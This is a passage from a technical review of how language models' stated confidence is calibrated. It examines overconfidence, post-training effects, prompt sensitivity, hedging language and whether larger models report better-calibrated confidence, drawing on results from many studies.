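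Their version of the measure is unusual, though. Take some cut-off, and let $H$ be the share of right answers with a confidence above it and $F$ the share of wrong answers. In the formulas that Dai and Wang give, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both have the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. Both quantities therefore come from the stated confidence, and the ratio doesn't compare it with a separate measure of performance. Their main cut-off, 0.9 of the full scale, also falls in different places. Ten values lie above it on the 0–100 scale, two on the 0–20 scale, and only the top value on a 0–10 scale. Calibration error doesn't depend on the cut-off, and it was also lower on the 0–20 scale, by 0.02 to 0.04 in the six main models. The 0–20 scale is worth trying, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

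Rounding alone can't explain why stated confidence is too high, because rounding to the nearest five should lower about as many numbers as it raises.

### Components that raise the number

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the source of the excess in two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their answers from 0 to 99. Just before the model writes its rating, the study measures the pull towards high numbers:

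$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\,\in\,\{70,75,80,85,90,99\}} z_c \;-\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\,\in\,\{0,10,15,20,25,30\}} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the score, before the softmax, of the first token of the number $c$.

To find the components behind a high $D$, the researchers took questions that the model had got wrong, replaced its answer with the right one, and kept the cases where this sharply lowered $D$. Qwen has more than half a million connections between components, too many to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimated each connection's effect. They multiplied the change in one component's output between the wrong-answer and right-answer runs by the gradient of $D$ with respect to the next component's input.

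In Qwen, the main contributors were feed-forward blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, they were two attention heads near the middle and several feed-forward blocks, mostly in later layers. In each model, the main contributors were largely the same on all three sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of $D$.

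The researchers then changed the ten most important components while the model rated its answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.570. Overwriting the components' outputs with their averages from the runs with right answers cut it to 0.018, and steering them at half strength cut it to 0.063. Steering gave the better Brier score, though, at 0.146 compared with 0.161, which suggests that overwriting removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers and brought Llama closer to a model that always states its average success rate. Gains on MMLU were smaller, with the best steering reducing ECE from 0.281 to 0.188 in Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 in Llama.

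Users who only want better numbers don't need these interventions. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to answers marked right or wrong without changing the model, lowered Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008. The interventions are more useful as evidence that a small set of components raises the stated number. These components act at the last position, where the model is choosing digits, so they may apply a general preference for high numbers after any evaluation of the answer. That would be compatible with the cached signal in Gemma, which forms earlier and at a different position.

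### Post-training

Language models may state high numbers because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, whatever their quality. Training with such a reward model teaches a language model to state higher numbers even if its internal estimate stays the same.

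A year earlier, Tian and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for models trained with human feedback, whose stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) likewise describes the early results as well-calibrated estimates from highly capable instruction-tuned models. The two findings are compatible because Tian and colleagues made a relative claim. RLHF makes token probabilities more extreme, so stated confidence could be better calibrated than those probabilities and still be too high.

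In later work, Kim and Kang found that stated confidence ranked answers better or worse than the token score depending on the prompt used to compute the token score. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. The token score of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed only the question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence was worse calibrated on average in both cases, with an ECE of 0.433 compared with about 0.31 for the token score.

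Direct evidence that post-training raises the stated number is limited. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, but much of the evidence for this concerns token probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), for example, used token probabilities to judge confidence in Llama-3.1-8B through three stages of post-training. The rate of confident errors ended at 3.83%, 13.7 times that of the base model.

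Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse calibrated in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Ghosh and colleagues planned a similar comparison for one 7-billion-parameter model but abandoned it because the base version used almost only two of the five confidence labels, "certain" and "no idea". Measuring stated confidence after each stage of training, as *Wired for Overconfidence* proposes, would show which stage raises it.

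### Neglect of the answer

Stated confidence should depend on the answer as well as the question. Kim and Kang cite a finding by Seo, Lim and Kim that it can be largely independent of the answer. In their own experiment, Kim and Kang gave the model an answer and had it write only the probability that the answer was correct. On average, the model rated the correct reference answer only 5.6 points higher than a plausible wrong answer from another model. It gave both answers the same number in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher number in 22%.

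The models took some account of the answer, since their average confidence was only 18% when it came from a different question altogether. They could tell that an answer was out of place but were poor at distinguishing a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Their confidence also depended on spelling. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, the models gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, about twice the average difference between a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The standard form was also closer to what the models usually wrote themselves.

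These were models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B, which rejected most of GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers, seems to do better.

A control experiment in *Wired for Overconfidence* seems to show more severe neglect. The researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answer with several alternatives and measured the change in $D$:

| Replacement for Qwen's wrong answer | Average change in $D$ |
|---|---|
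| The right answer | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| An unrelated answer of similar length | −8.68 |

The paper concludes that the components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. However, the search for these components used only questions on which the right answer lowered Qwen's confidence. A separate search on questions where the right answer raised confidence found ten entirely different components. The conclusion therefore applies to one circuit on selected questions, and Qwen's overall confidence may be more sensitive to correctness than that circuit is.

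### Who gave the answer and how the prompt asks

Chat models mark each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared a model's confidence in answers placed in its own turn and in the user's turn. The models were more confident, and worse calibrated, when the answer appeared as their own. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would be expected to have the opposite effect. The researchers recommend putting the answer in the user's message before asking the model for its confidence.

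Some preference for a model's own answers remains even when the model isn't told who wrote them. In Kim and Kang's unlabeled test, a model's own wrong answer still received 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. This gap may reflect the model's internal state rather than a distortion in reporting, because a model usually gives the answer it finds most likely and so should be more confident in it than in a rival. A change in confidence that comes only from moving the same text between turns is harder to justify.

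The form of the request matters too. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a decision to answer or pass. The number and the label had a rank correlation of only 0.13, the label and the decision 0.25, and the number and the decision −0.07. The decision earned one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one and scored zero for a pass. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

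$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above two thirds. A model that acted on a confidence of 90% would never pass, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

The correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Most of the numbers were close to 100, and correlations tend to be low when numbers vary so little. The three requests also differ in more than wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests smaller changes, such as asking for "certainty" instead of "confidence" or using a scale to 1 instead of 10, and also reports low robustness, although larger models were more consistent. The order of solving and rating may matter too, given the reversal Miao and Ungar found when one prompt asked for both.

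A request for confidence that comes after the answer can't change the activations at the answer. If two wordings of the request produce different numbers for the same question and answer, the difference must arise later, in how the model retrieves the confidence signal, adds to it or converts it into a number.

### Hedging words

People often express doubt with words such as "probably" or "I think" instead of numbers. A model might use these words differently from its readers and still be informative, provided it uses each one at a consistent level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase $E$, they averaged the model's confidence over the $S$ sentences in which it used the phrase:

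$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ contains } E} \text{conf}(s)$$

The confidence in a sentence, $\text{conf}(s)$, was the share of other sampled replies that did not contradict it, according to another language model.

Within one dataset, the confidence that each phrase expressed was fairly stable. A phrase's average confidence on one set of questions differed from the model's confidence in individual sentences on new questions by 0.08 to 0.16. When the new questions came from a different dataset, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29.

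Most models also kept the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed in Qwen3-1.7B. The phrases also had similar averages within a dataset, with a standard deviation of 8% to 29% of the mean. Telling four of the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty brought the averages closer.

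So a model can use "probably" in its own, roughly consistent way within one kind of task. Whether it does so across tasks is less clear than the results suggest, because the average confidence behind the word can change even if the model's rule for using it doesn't. Suppose a model writes "probably" whenever its confidence is between 0.5 and 0.9. Its confidence in those cases might average 0.85 on easy questions and 0.55 on hard ones. The averages did tend to rise with accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.6 in eight of the 13 models. A better test would be whether a model switches phrases at the same confidence in every task.

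### Reading a single number

Suppose a model says it is 95% sure of an answer. If 95% is the figure it gives most often, a reader learns mainly that the model did not choose one of its rarer, lower figures. A reply of 70% from the same model would be more informative. Answers given with 95% confidence are also probably correct less than 95% of the time, but measuring the gap requires graded answers from the same model on similar questions.

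The stated confidence may depend more on the question than on the answer. One way to check is to have the model rate a rival answer in the same format. If "form" and "burrow" both receive 95%, the ratings are no reason to prefer either. Comparisons between answers should use the same wording and scale, and place the answer in the same speaker's turn. A threshold chosen under one prompt may not suit another. If the assistant hedges in words, the presence of a hedge is usually more informative than its exact phrasing.

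A model's stated confidence can change by chance when it is asked the same question again. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when researchers asked a Claude model for several ratings on the same question, the average standard deviation was about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 13 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On GPQA, a single rating of 80% could easily have been 67% or 93%.

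## Whether stated confidence improves with model size

Several teams have reported that larger language models state better-calibrated confidence. Size here means the number of parameters, or trained weights, so a 14B model has 14 billion. Larger models also answer more questions correctly, which can lower calibration error even if their stated confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

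### The case for improvement

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Kumaran and colleagues later adapted the set for their abstention study. Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, although all four were overconfident. The order was the same when they asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. On similar questions in Chinese, the calibration of four Qwen2.5 models improved with each increase in size from 3B to 72B.

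This result agreed with Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models evaluate their own answers better, though they measured token probabilities. But the models in each of OpenAI's pairs also differed greatly in accuracy. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly, compared with 8.1% for o1-mini.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, gave 15 newer models 200 private multiple-choice questions, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times. The table compares larger and smaller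 models from the same generation. The study doesn't give parameter counts, so "larger" means the higher tier in a company's range.

| Larger / smaller model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% / 69.0% | 0.103 / 0.145 | 0.069 / 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 / Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% / 70.8% | 0.149 / 0.183 | 0.141 / 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 / Sonnet 4 | 67.3% / 57.8% | 0.191 / 0.251 | 0.124 / 0.169 |
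| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 82.7% / 55.3% | 0.103 / 0.367 | 0.086 / 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash | 69.4% / 60.6% | 0.213 / 0.227 | 0.198 / 0.188 |
| GPT-5 Standard / Nano | 76.6% / 70.5% | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.083 |

The larger model had the better Brier score in all six pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both scored slightly better than a human volunteer (0.105) who had internet access and one minute per question. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, far worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

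The larger model was also more accurate in all six pairs, and in two of them it had the higher ECE.

### How accuracy lowers calibration error

Suppose a model always states the same confidence $c$, and a share $a$ of its answers are right. All its answers fall in one bin, so

$$\text{ECE} = |c - a|, \qquad \text{Brier} = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its Brier score falls from 0.41 to 0.17, but its AUROC stays at 0.5.

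Real models come close to this. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA. The models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tasks.

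The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 models on ARC-Challenge. The fourth column gives the ECE of an imaginary model with the same accuracy that always states 90% confidence.

| Size | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 90% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.492 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.150 | 0.554 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.579 |
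| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.655 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) falls by 95% from the smallest model to the largest, but the imaginary model's ECE falls by about as much. At 7B and 14B, the imaginary model is slightly better calibrated than the real models. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence.

Recalibration removes most of the difference in calibration error between model sizes. Shen applied Platt scaling, using 200 graded answers from each question set. On ARC-Challenge, the ECE of the 0.5B model fell from 0.497 to 0.022, while that of the 14B model rose slightly to 0.033. But the 0.5B model's AUROC is still 0.522, so its recalibrated confidence would be of little help in choosing which answers to trust.

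The rise in AUROC to 0.655 suggests a real gain in discrimination, because a model that always stated the same confidence couldn't produce it. The margin of error is roughly 0.06 either way, since the 14B model got only about 104 of the 1,271 test questions wrong, but the result is still clearly above chance. On TruthfulQA, AUROC rose similarly, from 0.477 at 0.5B to 0.629 at 14B.

The other families show less of a trend. The three Llama models had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54 on ARC-Challenge. Gemma 3 12B was right 89.2% of the time on the same questions, with an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.640, so the same model's stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well on one set of questions and hardly at all on another.

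Shen also tested whether stated confidence could be used to decide which of a model's answers to accept. The method uses 200 marked answers to pick a confidence threshold that should, with 95% certainty, keep errors among the accepted answers below 20%, provided the new questions are of the same kind. It found such a threshold for only three of the 22 combinations of model and task. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.8% of the questions under its threshold, but it was already right on 91.8%, so filtering by confidence made almost no difference. On TruthfulQA it answered 43.6% of the questions, and the error rate fell from 21.5% overall to 14.2% on those it answered. With a limit of 10%, the method found no threshold for any combination.

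Flaws in a test can also distort measured accuracy and therefore calibration. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, and would have looked well calibrated if it also stated high confidence. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

### The same effect in other results

Changing the difficulty of the questions has much the same effect as changing the size of the model. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, stated confidence averaged over 11 models had an ECE of 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. Its AUROC was nearly the same on both, at 0.64 and 0.66. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence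 changes less than their accuracy does. The same questions are easier for a larger model, so it will look less overconfident even if its stated confidence is unchanged.

If accuracy keeps rising and stated confidence doesn't keep up, a model becomes underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on SciQ. GPT-o3 was the most accurate, at 98.1%, but its average stated confidence was only 82.7%, and it had the highest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.15.

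The Brier scores in *Confidence Bench* need a similar adjustment. A model with accuracy $a$ that always stated $a$ as its confidence would get a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. The reduction below this baseline roughly measures how much the variation in a model's confidence improves its score. For Claude Opus 4.6, the baseline is $0.76 \times 0.24 = 0.182$, and its actual score of 0.103 is 43% lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same score, but its higher accuracy gives it a baseline of 0.143, so the reduction is only 28%.

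On this measure, the larger Claude model is still ahead in all three generations, by 10 to 16 percentage points. The advantage disappears for GPT-5, where the reduction is 35% for Standard and 36% for Nano. But Nano refused to answer 18.7% of the questions, often for copyright reasons, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Nano never stated that low confidence, so its result probably looks better than it should. Gemini 2.5 Pro does no better than its baseline, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash does 5% better than its own baseline. The evidence that size helps beyond improving accuracy is therefore consistent for Claude but mixed for GPT-5 and Gemini.

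Accuracy also complicates the calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale AI, which keeps a leaderboard for the test, uses the models' stated confidence to calculate a root-mean-square calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result is usually higher than ECE and the two aren't directly comparable. For a model that always states 100% confidence, both equal the share of wrong answers. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026, shown here in percentage points, with the share of wrong answers in the last column.

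| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 95 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

The three most accurate models have the lowest calibration errors. But Gemini's error is only 4 points lower than it would be if the model always wrote 100%, compared with about 20 points lower for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, has since measured accuracies of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. A model that accurate could write 100% every time and have a calibration error of about 45, lower than any in the table.

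Some of the measured overconfidence may come from mistakes in the answer key. According to the same entry, a FutureHouse investigation suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is counted as confidently wrong.

### Tests where accuracy hardly varies

Michael and colleagues designed a set of questions, LifeEval, on which most models have nearly the same accuracy. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25, and asks the model to guess his age at death and state the probability that the guess is within five years. The researchers varied the sex, the minimum age and the allowed error of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables then give the actual probability that a guess $k$ is within $r$ years:

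$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the probability of surviving to age $i$, given the person's sex and minimum age, and $q_i$ is the probability of dying at that age. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48.4%.

The models' accuracy was almost the same, but their ECE ranged from 0.025 to 0.267, so their stated confidence differed in quality. The researchers also regressed each model's overconfidence on question difficulty to measure how well its confidence adjusted. For a model that guesses about as well as possible, the slope is near 1 if it always states the same confidence and near 0 if its confidence falls in step with its chance of being right.

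| Model | Score | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 0.040 | 0.18 |

The two Llama models are the only pair in the study that are from the same generation and have published sizes. The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but its slope was only slightly lower and its ECE was higher. On the other five sets of questions, the 70B model had the lower ECE. On three of these, the two models' average confidence differed by less than one point, while the 70B model's accuracy was 4 to 8 points higher.

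A check for memorised answers also shows the accuracy effect. Michael and colleagues used a language model to flag responses that seemed to draw on the life tables, then repeated the analysis without them. The 70B model's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.093, below the 8B model's 0.116. But the remaining questions were easier for the 70B model, whose score rose from 53.5% to 66.3% while its average confidence rose only from 72% to 74%.

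One of the other sets, HaluEval, comes closer to a fair comparison. The models rated the same prepared answers, 52% of which were correct, so their own ability to answer didn't matter. Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.14 and an average confidence of 64%, compared with 0.20 and 71% for the 8B model. The larger model was therefore less overconfident overall, which alone could account for its lower ECE. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether the 70B model was better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

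Shen's results also contain pairs of models with similar accuracy, though from different families:

| Task | Smaller model | Accuracy | AUROC | Larger model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.554 | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.538 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.579 | Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.509 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.9% | 0.495 | Gemma 3 4B | 41.2% | 0.527 |
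| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 0.581 | Gemma 3 12B | 67.1% | 0.640 |

The smaller model discriminates better in the ARC-Challenge pairs, and the larger model does in the TruthfulQA pairs. These results show no general advantage for the larger model, though most of the differences are small and the families differ in training as well as size.

### Size, newer training and reasoning

Comparisons between commercial models often mix the effect of size with the effects of newer training and more reasoning. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so the two have the same number of parameters, but trained R1 to reason at length before answering. On LifeEval, R1's confidence followed the difficulty of the questions almost perfectly, while V3's mostly didn't. R1 may have done better partly by recalling the life tables, since 71.5% of its responses clearly used specific values from them,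 compared with 0.7% of V3's.

But R1 was also better calibrated than V3 on two datasets where remembering the life tables couldn't help and the models' accuracy differed by less than one point. R1's ECE was 0.04 on SciQ, compared with 0.11 for V3, and 0.10 on SAT reading questions, compared with 0.24. V3 was underconfident on both. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also did well on LifeEval, though it clearly used the tables in only one response. Training a model to reason can therefore greatly change its stated confidence without changing its size.

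The three versions of GPT-5 in *Confidence Bench* share the same weights and differ only in reasoning effort. Their Brier scores were 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. At low effort, GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and Nano (0.133). The scores varied by 0.006 to 0.021 between runs, so the exact order is uncertain, but changing the effort mattered about as much as changing the model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that size and reasoning contribute independently. But they varied the effort only for the largest GPT-5 model, so they can't tell whether more reasoning would help the smaller ones equally.

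Newer training also matters. The Brier score fell from 0.251 to 0.145 between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.191 to 0.103 between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6. Both drops are larger than the gap between Opus and Sonnet in any generation. Sonnet 4.6 also scored slightly better than Opus 4.5, the larger model of the previous generation. Anyone comparing an old small model with a new large one would probably attribute some of this improvement to size.

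### Long answers and rewording

Some studies find little or no improvement with size, though they measure something other than a single stated number. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied multi-sentence answers and summaries of news articles. These can be partly right, so "70% confident" might mean a 70% chance that everything in the answer is right, or certainty that 70% of it is. The researchers had each model rate its answer several times on a scale from 0 to 5, and treated the share of ratings at each level as the model's confidence that the answer deserved that rating. They also used agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence. They tested five models, including Llama 2 at 13B and 70B, and concluded that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated. These models are now old, and the result may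 not carry over to a model that states a single percentage.

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, found no consistent relationship between size and calibration in Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. They fine-tuned the models as classifiers and measured confidence by the class probabilities, so the results are not direct evidence about stated confidence. The three models still suit a comparison of sizes, because Meta trained them all from scratch on the same text. The 7B and 13B models were almost equally accurate at recognising paraphrases, at 89.0% and 89.1%.

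A good confidence estimate should also stay the same when only the wording changes, and change when the meaning of the answer does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports only mild gains on these measures with size in models from 7B to 123B, and the gains were often inconsistent across methods and models. This trend pools stated confidence with several other ways of estimating confidence. Stated confidence alone was very stable but barely changed when the answer did. It scored 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA on a sensitivity measure where a perfect method would score 1.

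### A cleaner test

To test whether size itself improves stated confidence, researchers would need models from one family, trained on the same data in the same way. They would have to ask each model for its confidence with the same prompt and the same amount of reasoning, then compare AUROC at matched accuracy.

Matching models on accuracy matters even for AUROC, because models of different sizes get different questions wrong. If a large model fails only on questions that look hard, it can separate its right answers from its wrong ones just by judging how hard each question looks. A smaller model that also fails on many ordinary-looking questions can't separate them this way, so the larger model would have the higher AUROC even if both were equally good at judging difficulty.

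The simplest way to match accuracy is to have every model rate the same set of prepared answers, as in HaluEval, and compare the models' AUROCs. This tests how well a model judges an answer it is given, which may differ from how well it judges its own. To test models on their own answers, researchers could choose a different set of questions for each model so that all the models are right equally often. Because the sets would differ, they would also need to check that the wrong answers in each set were equally easy to spot from the question.

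They could do this by comparing stated confidence with an estimate based only on the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates an estimator that is given each question's chance of being answered correctly, but not the answer itself. With those chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimator gets a nearly perfect ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. If a larger model's stated confidence improved only as much as a question-based estimate did, the gain would come from a better sense of which questions are hard.

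No study described here meets all these conditions, and the most detailed evidence comes from models with 14B parameters or fewer. Shen ran compressed versions of these models on a laptop, using multiple-choice questions and one main prompt. When the prompt was reworded for three of the models on TruthfulQA, their median confidence stayed at 90% to 95% and their AUROCs at 0.54 to 0.58. The weak discrimination therefore doesn't seem to depend on the wording of the prompt.

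Larger models may do better than these results suggest. The six models in Dai and Wang's study, most of them larger, all had AUROCs of at least 0.74, while the highest in Shen's study was 0.655. However, the two studies used different questions and prompts, and those figures still need replicating. In Shen's Qwen models on ARC-Challenge, AUROC rose most at the last step, from 7B to 14B, but five sizes are too few to show whether discrimination keeps improving beyond 14B or levels off.

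## Why larger models might report their confidence better

If larger models do state more informative confidence at equal accuracy, they may have a better internal signal of whether their answers are right, or they may have a better readout, the process that turns that signal into a number or phrase.

A simple model shows how the two combine. Let $S$ be the internal signal, $R$ the stated confidence, and $C$ correctness, coded 1 or 0. Suppose the stated confidence depends on correctness only through the signal, so that $R = aS + e$, where $e$ is noise unrelated to $S$ and $C$. Then the covariance of $R$ and $C$ is $a$ times the covariance of $S$ and $C$, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

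$$\text{corr}(R, C) = \text{corr}(R, S) \times \text{corr}(S, C)$$

The first factor on the right measures the readout and the second measures the signal. The last column of the table shows how much better the signal predicts correctness than the stated confidence does.

| | Readout | Signal | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Better signal, same readout | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
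| Same signal, better readout | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

When only the internal signal improves, the stated confidence improves too, but the gap between them widens. A widening gap is therefore not evidence that larger models are worse at reporting what they represent. To test whether they are, researchers have to measure the correlation between the stated confidence and the signal.

The formula fails if the stated confidence also depends on something other than $S$ that predicts correctness, such as the wording of the question. Stated confidence can then correlate with correctness more strongly than the product implies. $S$ must also be the signal that the model uses for its report. For example, token probability explains little of Gemma's stated confidence, so using it as $S$ would make Gemma's readout look worse than it is.

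### Evidence for a better signal

The claim that larger models are better at judging whether they know an answer goes back to Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested pretrained models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities for the answer letters. P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, also improved with size on almost every task. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 50% raised accuracy, and the gain was greater in larger models.

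Part of this gain may come from rising accuracy, as it does for stated confidence. But larger models also had a harder task, because each model judged its own answers, and for models of every size, answers from large models were harder to judge than answers from small ones.

Kadavath and colleagues also studied P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates from the question alone. They had a model answer each question 30 times and used the share of right answers as the target. They added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict this share. After training on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On tasks outside this training, it reached 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.606 for completing stories. AUROC on these tasks generally rose with model size.

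P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

The model doesn't write out any of these measures itself. P(True) is a token probability, and P(IK) comes from an output that the researchers trained for this purpose. The team did try having a model answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage, but dropped the approach after early experiments showed no major gains on new tasks. Their results therefore suggest that larger models have a better signal, but don't show whether they put it into words better.

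P(IK) could also improve because a model gets better at predicting which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had similar ability but were trained on different text.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 46% | 41% |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 41% | 48% |

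Each model gave higher P(IK) values to the questions that only it could answer. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the differences, 5 to 7 points, are small.

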